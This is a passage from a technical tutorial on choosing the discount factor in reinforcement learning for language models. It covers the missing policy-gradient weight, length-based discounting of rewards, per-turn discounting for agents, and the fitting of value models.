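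They show that the guidance factor limits the number of policies the planner can choose from. For fixed states, actions and rewards, these are the policies that would be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At $\gamma = 0$ there is only one, barring ties, because the best action is always the one with the largest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as $\gamma$ rises. In a problem with ten states and two actions, it eventually contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, unless every state offers the maximum reward. A planner with little data and many candidate policies can easily choose one that fits the errors in its estimate of the transition probabilities.

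The bound that Jiang and colleagues prove on the planner's loss has one term for each side of the trade-off. With $n$ observations of each action in each state, rewards of at most $R_{\max}$ and a set $\Pi_\gamma$ of candidate policies, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

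with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness and disappears when $\gamma = \gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the cost of errors in the estimate. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies its leading factor by 100, and offsetting that takes 10,000 times as much data.

In 1,000 random problems with an evaluation factor of 0.99, raising the guidance factor steadily improved performance in the estimated environment. In the true environment, performance first improved and then got worse. The best guidance factor was higher when the planner had more data. If the estimate were perfect, a shorter horizon would save computation but could not improve the policy. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study which features of the rewards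 and transitions limit the loss from a shorter horizon in that case.

These results carry over only partly to text with a terminal reward. At the token level, there are no transition probabilities to overfit. The random problems also give a reward in every state, so a short-sighted planner can still use nearby rewards to choose between actions. When the only reward comes at the end, a short-sighted planner far from the end has almost no reward information to guide that choice.

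A value model can still overfit. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show what a lower discount factor does when a learner trains one by temporal differences. Each update moves $V(s)$ in proportion to the temporal-difference error. Writing $s'$ for the next state, multiplying this error by $\gamma_{\text{eval}}/\gamma$ and rearranging gives

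$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}{\gamma}\,r + \gamma_{\text{eval}}V(s') - V(s) - \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V(s)$$

This is the error under the intended discount factor, with a rescaled reward and one extra term. The extra term is the one that a penalty on $V(s)^2$ would add. Lowering $\gamma$ is therefore equivalent to penalizing large predictions and changing the reward scale and learning rate. Such penalties, known as regularization, are a standard way to prevent overfitting.

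In small grid worlds, a lower discount factor made the value estimates more accurate when data was scarce, and an ordinary penalty on the model's parameters helped about as much. Both helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the starting state influenced later states for a long time. With rewards of 0 and 1, though, a penalty that pulls every prediction towards 0 biases the model towards predicting certain failure.

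Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea in neural networks. They trained PPO on simulated robots with discount factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1 for the value model, and scored it by the undiscounted return. They switched off λ, a second source of decay. The best discount factor was below 1 in every task. Part of the benefit came from lower noise in the returns used to train the value model, but discounting still helped when they trained the model to predict only one step ahead, which removes much of that noise.

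Zhang and colleagues then let the value model average over extra transitions sampled from each state. The extra transitions lowered performance in four of six tasks at a discount factor of 1, but did no comparable harm at 0.99. They infer that a network generalizes less well to unfamiliar states when it has to predict over a longer horizon. If they are right, this effect is no reason to discount in GRPO or RLOO, which have no value model.

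### The missing weight

Discounting enters the policy gradient in two places. For the discounted goal $J_\gamma$, the policy gradient theorem gives

$$\nabla_\theta J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The discount inside $Q_\gamma$ accounts for the delay from the action to its rewards, and the outer weight $\gamma^t$ accounts for the delay from the start of the episode to the action. Both are necessary because $J_\gamma$ discounts every reward from the start of the episode. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a decision at step 1,000 can hardly affect $J_\gamma$, so it should hardly affect the update.

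Most code omits the outer weight $\gamma^t$, so states collected from many episodes count equally, whether they came early or late. Tang and colleagues give the usual justification that $\gamma^t$ shrinks later updates too much when the goal is the undiscounted return, because the policy would learn almost nothing from the later part of an episode.

With a terminal reward $R$, the return from step $t$ is $\gamma^{T-1-t}R$, and multiplying it by the outer weight $\gamma^t$ gives $\gamma^{T-1}R$ at every step. Under the theorem, discounting therefore scales all steps of an episode by the same factor, which depends on the episode's length, and doesn't change how credit is divided among them. Late steps get relatively more credit only when the code omits the outer weight.

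If every attempt at the coat problem takes three steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted values before the three steps are 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.2. The credit for step 1 is 0.9 × 0.72 − 0.405 = 0.243.

| Step | Credit at γ = 1 | Credit at γ = 0.9, outer weight omitted | Credit at γ = 0.9, outer weight included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 20% off 150 leaves 120 | +0.3 | +0.243 | +0.243 |
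| 2. A further 10% is 15 | −0.6 | −0.54 | −0.486 |
| 3. 120 − 15 = 105 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.162 |

The last column is the first multiplied by 0.81. In the middle column, step 3 has gained weight relative to step 1. The distortion is mild over three steps, but over 1,000 steps it can determine whether the learner succeeds.

In the earlier example of independent even choices, where only the first affects the reward, the learner needed about 1,000 episodes for 1,000 choices. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the outer weight omitted, it needs about 26 billion, because the first choice gets almost no weight compared with the irrelevant late ones. If only the last choice affects the reward, it needs about 49. Discounting without the outer weight therefore helps when the decisive steps come near the end and can greatly slow learning when they come early.

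### An update without an objective

In *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2014), Thomas showed that several popular algorithms for discounted rewards produce biased estimates of the gradient they are meant to follow. He argued that the bias makes them better suited to maximizing average reward per step. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019), Nota and Thomas proved that the update without $\gamma^t$ is not, in general, the gradient of any objective.

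Their counterexample has two decisions. In the first state, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode with nothing. In the second state, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the good action in each state, each with its own parameter, and let $p_1'$ and $p_2'$ be their derivatives with respect to those parameters. The discounted goal is $\gamma p_1 p_2$. The true gradient and the update in common use are

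$$\nabla J_\gamma = (\gamma\, p_1' p_2,\ \ \gamma\, p_1 p_2') \qquad\qquad F = (\gamma\, p_1' p_2,\ \ p_1 p_2')$$

If $F$ were the gradient of some function, the derivative of its first component with respect to the second parameter would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to the first. These derivatives are $\gamma p_1' p_2'$ and $p_1' p_2'$, which differ whenever $\gamma$ is below 1.

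If $F$ were the slope of an objective, the change in that objective between two points would not depend on the route taken. From a point where both probabilities are near 0, raising $p_1$ to nearly 1 and then $p_2$ gives a total increase of about 1, but raising $p_2$ first and then $p_1$ gives an increase of about $\gamma$. Both routes end at the same point, so $F$ cannot be the slope of any objective when $\gamma < 1$.

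The flaw does no harm in this example because $F$ still raises both probabilities, so Nota and Thomas give another example where it does harm. In that example, $\gamma = 0$ and a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing action A over action B in every state.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the first state | +1 | −1 |
| Reward in the second state | −2 | +2 |
| Later reward that follows from the choice in the second state | +100 | −100 |

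Always choosing A earns 99 in total, while always choosing B earns −99. A is also better under the discounted goal, which at $\gamma = 0$ counts only the first reward. But the update adds $2p(1-p)$ from the first state and $-4p(1-p)$ from the second, where discounting removes the later 100. The sum is negative, so training drives the policy towards always choosing B, the worst policy under either goal. The outer weight would have removed the second state's contribution.

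Setting $\gamma$ to 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas point out that similar examples exist at 0.99 or higher when episodes are long. A terminal reward makes them easy to construct. Suppose an episode has 201 steps, and a single parameter sets the probability $p$ that a language model tries another approach, both at the first step and at the last. Trying another approach raises the chance of success by 0.3 at the first step and lowers it by 0.1 at the last. The steps in between don't matter. If the chance is otherwise 0.4, the success rate is $0.4 + 0.2p$, which is highest, at 0.6, when $p = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the delay of 200 steps shrinks the early benefit from 0.3 to 0.04. This is less than the late harm of 0.1, so the update drives $p$ to 0 and the success rate to 0.4.

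Nota and Thomas examined all eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library. All eight omit the outer weight, and only one of the original papers mentions it. A revision of October 2026 clarifies that the proof covers updates summed over whole episodes from the current policy, not each complete algorithm. For instance, PPO's steps on a fixed batch can follow the gradient of an objective defined by that batch, even if no single objective covers all of training.

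### How much the omission matters

Zhang and colleagues restored the outer weight in PPO and compared the two versions on 12 tasks, each pairing a simulated robot with a discount factor. The version without the weight did better on 8, even when the score was the discounted return. They suspected that training on late steps helps the network learn useful internal features, and the weighted version barely trains on those steps.

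To check this, they built a third version with two policies on top of shared layers. The acting policy learned with the outer weight, and the other learned from what the weight had removed. Late steps could then influence behaviour only through the shared layers. This version did better than the weighted one in all 8 tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5.

They also reversed the sign of the reward once $\gamma^t$ had fallen below 0.05, which happens after 59 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$. Training on late steps then reinforced the wrong behaviour, and ordinary PPO did much worse than both other versions in 10 of the 12 tasks. Omitting the weight therefore helps when late steps resemble early ones. In a long solution they may not, because planning an approach and writing out a final answer call for different skills.

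Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, defends the update as an approximate gradient of the undiscounted goal $J$. He rewrites that goal as a sum over states, $J = \sum_s d_\gamma(s)\,V_\gamma(s)$, where $d_\gamma(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$ plus $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected number of later visits. The product rule then gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d_\gamma(s)\,\nabla V_\gamma(s) + \sum_s V_\gamma(s)\,\nabla d_\gamma(s)$$

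The commonly used update is the first sum. It omits the second, which accounts for the policy's influence on which states the learner visits. Since the starting probabilities don't depend on the policy, the error from this omission is proportional to $1-\gamma$ times a bounded quantity. In the two-decision example, the error is $(1-\gamma)\,p_1'p_2$.

If $\gamma$ rises towards 1 during training, the error disappears. Nota proves that the gradient of the undiscounted goal then tends to zero, as in ordinary gradient ascent, provided that $1-\gamma$ shrinks at least as fast as a suitably decreasing learning rate. He acknowledges that standard neural networks rarely satisfy the smoothness condition he assumes. The proof also doesn't cover the common practice of keeping $\gamma$ fixed below 1.

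*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a fixed discount factor and separate parameters for every state, the update without the weight still reaches the best discounted policy. Omitting the weight changes how fast the policy learns in each state, but not which actions it favours there. This explains why the harmful examples need a parameter that several states share. The proof also assumes that episodes can begin in any state. Language models meet neither assumption, because they always begin with a prompt and their states share nearly all their parameters.

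For shared parameters, Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the correct and the actual weighting of states. Suppose that from any state, the chance that an episode lasts at least $m$ more steps is at most $\alpha$. The total difference between the two sets of normalized weights is then at most

$$\frac{2m}{1-\alpha}\,(1-\gamma)$$

The resulting error in the gradient also shrinks at least in proportion to $1-\gamma$. In their experiments on two small grid worlds and a simulated two-link pendulum, training with and without the outer weight generally became more alike as $\gamma$ approached 1. At lower discount factors, the version without the weight often learned faster.

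The bound is less useful for long episodes. Two sets of weights that each sum to 1 can differ by at most 2 in total, so the bound is informative only when the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds $m/(1-\alpha)$, which is at least the average episode length. For episodes of 1,000 steps, $\gamma$ must be above 0.999 for the bound to rule anything out.

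## Discounting when the steps are tokens or turns

Yang and colleagues find that nearly all frameworks for training language models use a discount factor of exactly 1 and that researchers rarely try another value. One reason is that texts have finite length.

A token is also an odd unit of time. One tokenizer may encode the number 108 as a single token while another splits it into three, so discounting would give the same solution two different returns. A mathematics problem doesn't change while the model writes. Longer solutions cost more to compute, but length usually matters much less than whether the answer is right. A model may choose its approach to a competition problem 10,000 tokens before its answer is graded, and at $\gamma = 0.999$ discounting would leave only 0.005% of the final reward to credit to that choice.

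Turns can be a more natural unit. *GEM* (2025) describes a game in which a language model guesses a hidden number between 1 and 50 and is told after each guess whether the number is larger or smaller. Lower discount factors brought the number of turns down towards about 5.6, which the paper gives as the optimum for binary search. Fewer guesses are better in this game, so the discounted return is close to the actual goal.

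### Two effects of one setting

The table shows the discounted returns of tokens in two correct answers at $\gamma = 0.999$, with a final reward of 1.

| Position of the token | Return in an answer of 500 tokens | Return in an answer of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 500th | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1,000th | – | 1 |

Discounting gives less credit to earlier steps in an answer, which weakens learning about early choices. At any given position, it also gives more credit to a shorter answer than to a longer one, which rewards brevity.

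Including the outer weight $\gamma^t$ rewards brevity without weakening the credit for early tokens. So does multiplying the final reward by $\gamma^{T-1}$ once and giving all tokens the same credit. The second method also avoids an objection in *GEM*, which calls the incentive from a lower discount factor incompatible with GRPO. GRPO computes one weight per attempt, so it can't use a return that changes from turn to turn, but it can use a final reward that already includes the discount.

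### The zero point of the reward

At $\gamma = 1$, adding a constant to the final reward is harmless because it raises every attempt's return by the same amount, which subtracting the group mean removes. When $\gamma < 1$, a constant $b$ adds $b\,\gamma^{T-1}$ to the return, which depends on the attempt's length $T$. The table shows discounted rewards at $\gamma = 0.999$ under three reward scales that rank policies identically without discounting.

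| Reward for success and failure | Success after 1,000 tokens | Failure after 100 tokens | Failure after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.37 | −0.91 | −0.37 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

If failure earns −1, discounting rewards a model that expects to fail for writing more, and if failure earns 1, discounting can make a quick failure worth more than a slow success. Only a reward of exactly 0 for failure avoids both problems.

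Code has to apply the discount before subtracting the group mean, or the same error can occur. If it subtracts the mean first, a failed attempt in a group where half the attempts succeed has a reward of −0.5 before discounting, and the discount again makes the penalty smaller for long failures.

### Blackwell optimality

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses discounting to shorten answers. It argues that a discount factor close enough to 1 does this without reducing accuracy.

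Let $p$ be a policy's probability of success, $L$ the average length of its successful attempts, $H$ the token limit and $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$. A success after $\tau$ tokens scores $(1-\varepsilon)^{\tau-1}$, which is about $1-(\tau-1)\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Failures score 0. Averaging over attempts gives the Taylor expansion

$$J_\gamma = p\,\big[1-\varepsilon(L-1)\big] + \text{error}, \qquad |\text{error}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2$$

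As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the success rate dominates the comparison between two policies, and length matters only when their success rates are equal. Failed attempts don't contribute to $L$, so discounting doesn't penalize the tokens in them.

A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, with a right-or-wrong terminal reward, every such policy has the highest achievable success rate and, among the policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts. They also prove that such a policy exists whenever the set of policies is finite. The difference between two policies' discounted scores is a polynomial in $\gamma$, so it changes sign only finitely often. Above the last sign change across all pairs, the ranking of the policies is fixed, so the top-ranked policy is Blackwell optimal.

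A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, so to apply the theorem, Ayoub and colleagues consider the deployed model, which always picks the most probable token. Only finitely many such policies exist under a token limit, though training still optimizes the version that samples its tokens.

### How close to 1 is close enough

Suppose one policy solves 80% of problems in 1,000 tokens and another solves 70% in 500. If every success has exactly the stated length, the more accurate policy has the higher discounted score when $0.8\,\gamma^{999} > 0.7\,\gamma^{499}$, which requires

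$$\gamma > \left(\frac{0.7}{0.8}\right)^{1/500} \approx 0.99973$$

At that value the effective horizon is about 3,700 tokens, nearly four times the length of the longer answer. Even at a discount factor of 0.999, the less accurate policy has the higher discounted return, 0.42 against 0.29. The threshold depends on the ratio of the success rates and the number of tokens saved.

| Success rate of the longer and shorter policy | Tokens saved | γ must exceed |
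|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 500 | 0.99973 |
| 80% and 79% | 500 | 0.999975 |
| 80% and 70% | 10,000 | 0.999987 |
| 80% and 79% | 10,000 | 0.9999987 |

A safe discount factor therefore exists for any finite set of problems, but its value depends on which shortcuts the model could learn, and nobody knows that in advance. Ayoub and colleagues derive an explicit bound, but it is much too strict to use. For a toy problem with ten states, deterministic transitions and one starting state, it guarantees safety only if $1-\gamma$ is below about $10^{-154}$.

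The theorem also describes the best policy, whereas training follows a gradient from wherever the model happens to be. Consider a group in which all eight attempts succeed. At $\gamma = 1$ it contributes nothing. With discounting, the rewards differ slightly by length, so the group teaches brevity and nothing else. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, it enlarges those slight differences to full size. The rewards are approximately $1-\varepsilon K_i$, where $K_i$ is the length of attempt $i$, and the standardized weights are approximately

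$$-\,\frac{K_i-\bar K}{\sigma_K}$$

where $\bar K$ and $\sigma_K$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths. The discount factor has dropped out. Moving it closer to 1 barely weakens the push towards short answers in these groups, until the differences become as small as the constant that code adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Leaving out the division restores the dependence on $\gamma$.

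### What happened to accuracy and length

In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the correctness reward, and only by the number of reasoning tokens $K$:

$$R = \gamma^{K}\,r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

All tokens of an attempt share this reward, so early tokens don't lose credit relative to late ones. The reward for correct formatting stays undiscounted, and the tokens of the final answer don't count towards $K$. Discounting the whole response instead lowered accuracy on grade-school problems by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

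They also added a KL penalty towards a reference policy that they refreshed periodically. Without it, a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. They evened out the total number of training tokens where the difference mattered, for instance by sampling more attempts in the discounted runs, since shorter answers give the learner fewer tokens to train on.

They searched over values of $\gamma$ and considered only those whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run. From these, they kept the value that gave the shortest answers. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and the other tests are harder.

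| Model | Test | Accuracy at γ = 1 (%) | Accuracy with discounting (%) | Mean tokens at γ = 1 | Mean tokens with discounting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 | 22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 | 37% |
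| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 | 43% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 | 14% |

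The first four rows are the most reliable because they average over three training runs and ten evaluation seeds. Accuracy in those rows changed by less than 0.3 points. The large gains on AMC and AIME deserve less weight because these tests are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement amounts to fewer than two additional correct answers.

The way they chose $\gamma$ ensures equal accuracy on the training problems, so the useful finding is that accuracy was also equal on the test problems. In a separate series of experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lower discount factors kept shortening the answers but could also reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts. The token limits in the main experiments ranged from 786 to 4,096. Reasoning models now write tens of thousands of tokens on hard problems, where the safe range for $\gamma$ is narrower and these results are a weak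 guide.

### Discounting by the turn

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, found that discounting did serious harm to agents. Their main test was AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps in which an agent carries out requests such as changing one alarm and disabling the others. Programs check the final state, for example whether the alarm has the right time. ProCredit runs these checks after every turn as well. If $\Phi_t$ is the fraction of checks that pass after turn $t$, that turn earns a progress reward of

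$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

with $c = 0.5$. A turn that undoes earlier work earns a negative reward, and one that only reads information earns 0. With turns numbered from 1 to $T$, the return is

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}R + \sum_{u=t}^{T}\gamma^{u-t}\,r_u$$

The credit for a turn has two parts. One compares the attempt's total score, including progress, with those of other attempts at the same task. The other is $G_t$ minus the mean return over all turns of all attempts at that task. At $\gamma = 1$, each turn's credit exceeds the next turn's by exactly the progress it made. Because progress counts, an attempt that fixes two of three alarm settings scores better than one that only reads the list, although both fail. The baseline is the same in every state, so this credit is not an advantage in the strict sense. Reading the list gets the same credit as the change that follows it, because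 both returns include all the progress.

Ma and colleagues describe the effect of a lower discount factor as a "length tax". Suppose the agent inserts a turn that changes nothing in the environment. Every later reward then arrives one turn later and picks up another factor of $\gamma$. If those rewards had a discounted value of $D_t$ at an earlier turn $t$, that turn's return falls by

$$D_t - \gamma D_t = (1-\gamma)\,D_t$$

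With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, each extra turn reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards by 5%, whether the extra turn is padding or a look at the documentation that prevents a mistake.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, with three runs per setting. Increasing the discount factor from 0.95 to 1 raised ProCredit's task completion from 68.5% to 71.5% with 4 billion parameters, from 68.2% to 78.2% with 9 billion and from 65.1% to 78.7% with 35 billion. Plain GRPO reached 66.3%, 72.8% and 75.0%. At the two larger sizes, a discount factor of 0.95 more than cancelled the benefit of the progress rewards. The difference at the smallest size is not much larger than the variation between runs. The next table divides the tasks by difficulty, which Ma and colleagues judged from GRPO's success rates.

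| Model and tasks | Turns at γ = 1 | Turns at γ = 0.95 | Success at γ = 1 (%) | Success at γ = 0.95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2 | 17.9 |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2 | 88.6 |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7 | 64.8 |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4 | 9.8 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removes steps that medium and hard tasks require but hardly hurts performance on easy tasks. However, the larger model dropped 6.6 points on easy tasks, which doesn't fit the second claim.

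A preference for short successes on the hard tasks themselves can't explain the larger model's loss there either, because the policy trained at $\gamma = 0.95$ does worse even when successes are discounted. Estimated from the average turn counts, its discounted success score on those tasks is about $0.098 \times 0.95^{24.1} = 0.03$, against $0.194 \times 0.95^{31.2} = 0.04$ for the policy trained at $\gamma = 1$.

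One likely cause is that habits learned on easier tasks spread through the shared parameters. In another run, Ma and colleagues discounted only the groups in which every attempt succeeded. The larger model's success rate on hard tasks still fell from 19.4% to 15.4%, although hard tasks rarely produce such groups. In the groups they examined from training at $\gamma = 0.95$, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in over 90% of cases, compared with 5% to 16% when they recalculated the credit at $\gamma = 1$. The other likely cause is weak credit for early turns. At the same discount of 0.95, the first turn of a 33-turn attempt receives only 19% of the final reward. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

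It also tests only one discount factor below 1. A factor of 0.95 has an effective horizon of 20 turns, shorter than the average attempt at a medium task. If a turn contains 2,000 tokens, 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.999974 per token, so a setting that is severe per turn can look extremely mild per token.

### Different discount factors for different rewards

A low discount factor can be useful for a reward that concerns only the last few tokens. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO on two kinds of reward. One came at the end and depended on correctness and length. The other was a penalty of 0.05 on each token of a repeated 40-token sequence. They gave each reward its own discount factor $\gamma_m$ and computed the advantage as

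$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l}\sum_{m}\gamma_m^{\,l}\,r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests.

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
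| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Mild discounting of the repetition penalty helped on three of the four tests, presumably because it concentrated the penalty near the repeated words. But when the correctness reward was discounted with a factor of 0.99, the model did worse on every test than it had before reinforcement learning.

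A lower discount factor for the correctness reward also made the model abandon lines of reasoning sooner. Yeo and colleagues found that the word "alternatively", a crude sign of a change of approach, became more frequent. In a sample from the model trained at 0.99, the reasoning changes direction every sentence or two without working anything out. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model undervalued the intermediate results that lead to a correct answer, because only the tokens shortly before that answer received much reward.

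Their final reward complicates this explanation. Correct answers earned between 1 and 2, with shorter ones earning more. Wrong answers earned from −10 for very short ones up to 0 at the maximum length. An attempt that hit the limit of 14,336 tokens also earned −10. At $\gamma = 0.999$, this last penalty shrinks to about −0.000006 at the first token. Discounting therefore removed most of the deterrent against running over the limit, as well as the credit for early reasoning.

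The penalty was deliberately milder for long wrong answers to encourage more thought on hard problems. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. Discounting a reward of −1 for failure unintentionally creates the same kind of incentive.

### Choosing γ

The evidence supports starting at 1 and lowering the discount factor only to shorten successful attempts. A procedure for doing so has five steps.

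1. Train at $\gamma = 1$ and record accuracy and length separately for easy, medium and hard problems. If the lengths are acceptable, keep this setting.
2. Decide what to count. Reasoning tokens are a reasonable choice for mathematics, and turns for an agent whose tool calls are slow. Leave formatting and the final answer out.
3. Set the reward for failure to 0, multiply the correctness reward by $\gamma^K$ once per attempt, and only then subtract the baseline. With GRPO, leave out the division by the standard deviation.
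4. Choose a first value from an acceptable exchange rate. To trade at most 1% of successes for each 1,000 tokens saved, use $0.99^{1/1000} \approx 0.99999$. At 2,000 tokens per turn, this is about 0.98 per turn.
5. Search by bisection, as Ayoub and colleagues did, but check accuracy on hard problems held out from training. The average can stay level while the hard problems get worse.

An explicit length cost is clearer when failed attempts should also be cheap. To see the difference, write the discount on a success after $n$ steps of delay as

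$$\gamma^n = 1 - (1-\gamma)\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1})$$

Discounting a success is the same as giving the full reward and subtracting a penalty of $1-\gamma$ for each step, with later penalties discounted. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this penalty alone to train a network that predicts how much text remains. Ayoub and colleagues call a small penalty per token equivalent to discounting, but this is true only for successes, because a discounted failure scores 0 whatever its length.

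Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem if it writes 5,000 tokens. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the expected return is about 0.03 for trying and 0 for giving up immediately, so the model should try. If each token instead carries an undiscounted penalty of 0.0001, charged whether or not the attempt succeeds, the expected return for trying is 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45, and the model should give up. Giving up may be right for a paid service with a tight budget and wrong for research mathematics, and a trainer who sets an explicit penalty has to make that choice openly.

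An explicit penalty also suits a fixed budget, or an agent whose actions use different amounts of resources. Yang and colleagues list several existing forms. LCPO puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes departures from it. LEASH raises the penalty when answers exceed the target and lowers it when they fall short. DAPO penalizes only the excess over a threshold. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a length reward among correct answers that depends on how many attempts in the group succeeded, so that it encourages brevity mainly on easy questions. The paper also assigns −1 to an answer that exceeds the length limit and 0 to an ordinary wrong one. Such a reward is safe at $\gamma = 1$, but discounting would shrink the penalty most for the longest answers.

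## Training a value model and deciding how far to trust it

Unlike a group baseline or a discount factor, a value model takes into account what each step contains. It predicts the chance of success from the text so far, so its prediction can drop at the sentence that contains a mistake. The trainer uses the parameter λ to set how much weight these predictions get relative to the final result.

### Fitting the network

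The usual value model is a copy of the language model with a new output layer that returns one number at each position instead of probabilities for the next token. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, note that this second network roughly doubles the memory needed for training.

The simplest training target is the result of the attempt. If $\phi$ is the value model's parameters, training reduces

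$$L(\phi) = \sum_t \big(V_\phi(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

Every position in an attempt has the same target. In the failed attempt at the coat problem, the target is 0 everywhere, even after the good first step. This does no harm over many attempts, because the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the targets. Of the attempts that contain the good first step, 80% succeed, so the best prediction there is 0.8. In long texts, states rarely recur, so the network has to infer such averages from similar states. The 10,000 targets in a 10,000-token attempt all repeat a single verdict, so a value model trained on few attempts can easily overfit.

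Most recipes start with *value pretraining*. The trainer freezes the policy so that the true values stay fixed, then samples attempts from the policy and fits the value model to their results. Policy training begins only when the value model's predictions have stopped improving.

Two numbers show how well the fit is going. The value loss is the average squared error. The explained variance compares the prediction errors with the spread of the results:

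$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Explained variance is 1 when the value model predicts perfectly, 0 when it does no better than a constant prediction, and negative when it does worse. This measure can be misleading.

- Its ceiling is usually below 1. If the model is equally likely to take a first step worth 0.8 or one worth 0.2, even the true values explain only 36% of the variance after that step, and none before it.
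- A value model can score well by recognizing hard prompts. If half the prompts have a success rate of 90% and half 10%, predicting just those rates gives 0.64, with no information about any step.
- It ignores constant errors. Predictions that are all 0.3 too high have the same explained variance as correct ones, though a higher value loss.

It is worth computing explained variance separately among attempts at the same prompt and at early and late positions, and comparing the value model's average prediction with the average result.

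### Generalized advantage estimation

The temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ is one estimate of the advantage, and it relies on the predicted value immediately after the step. Another estimate waits $k$ steps before it relies on a prediction:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \Big(\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l\,r_{t+l}\Big) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

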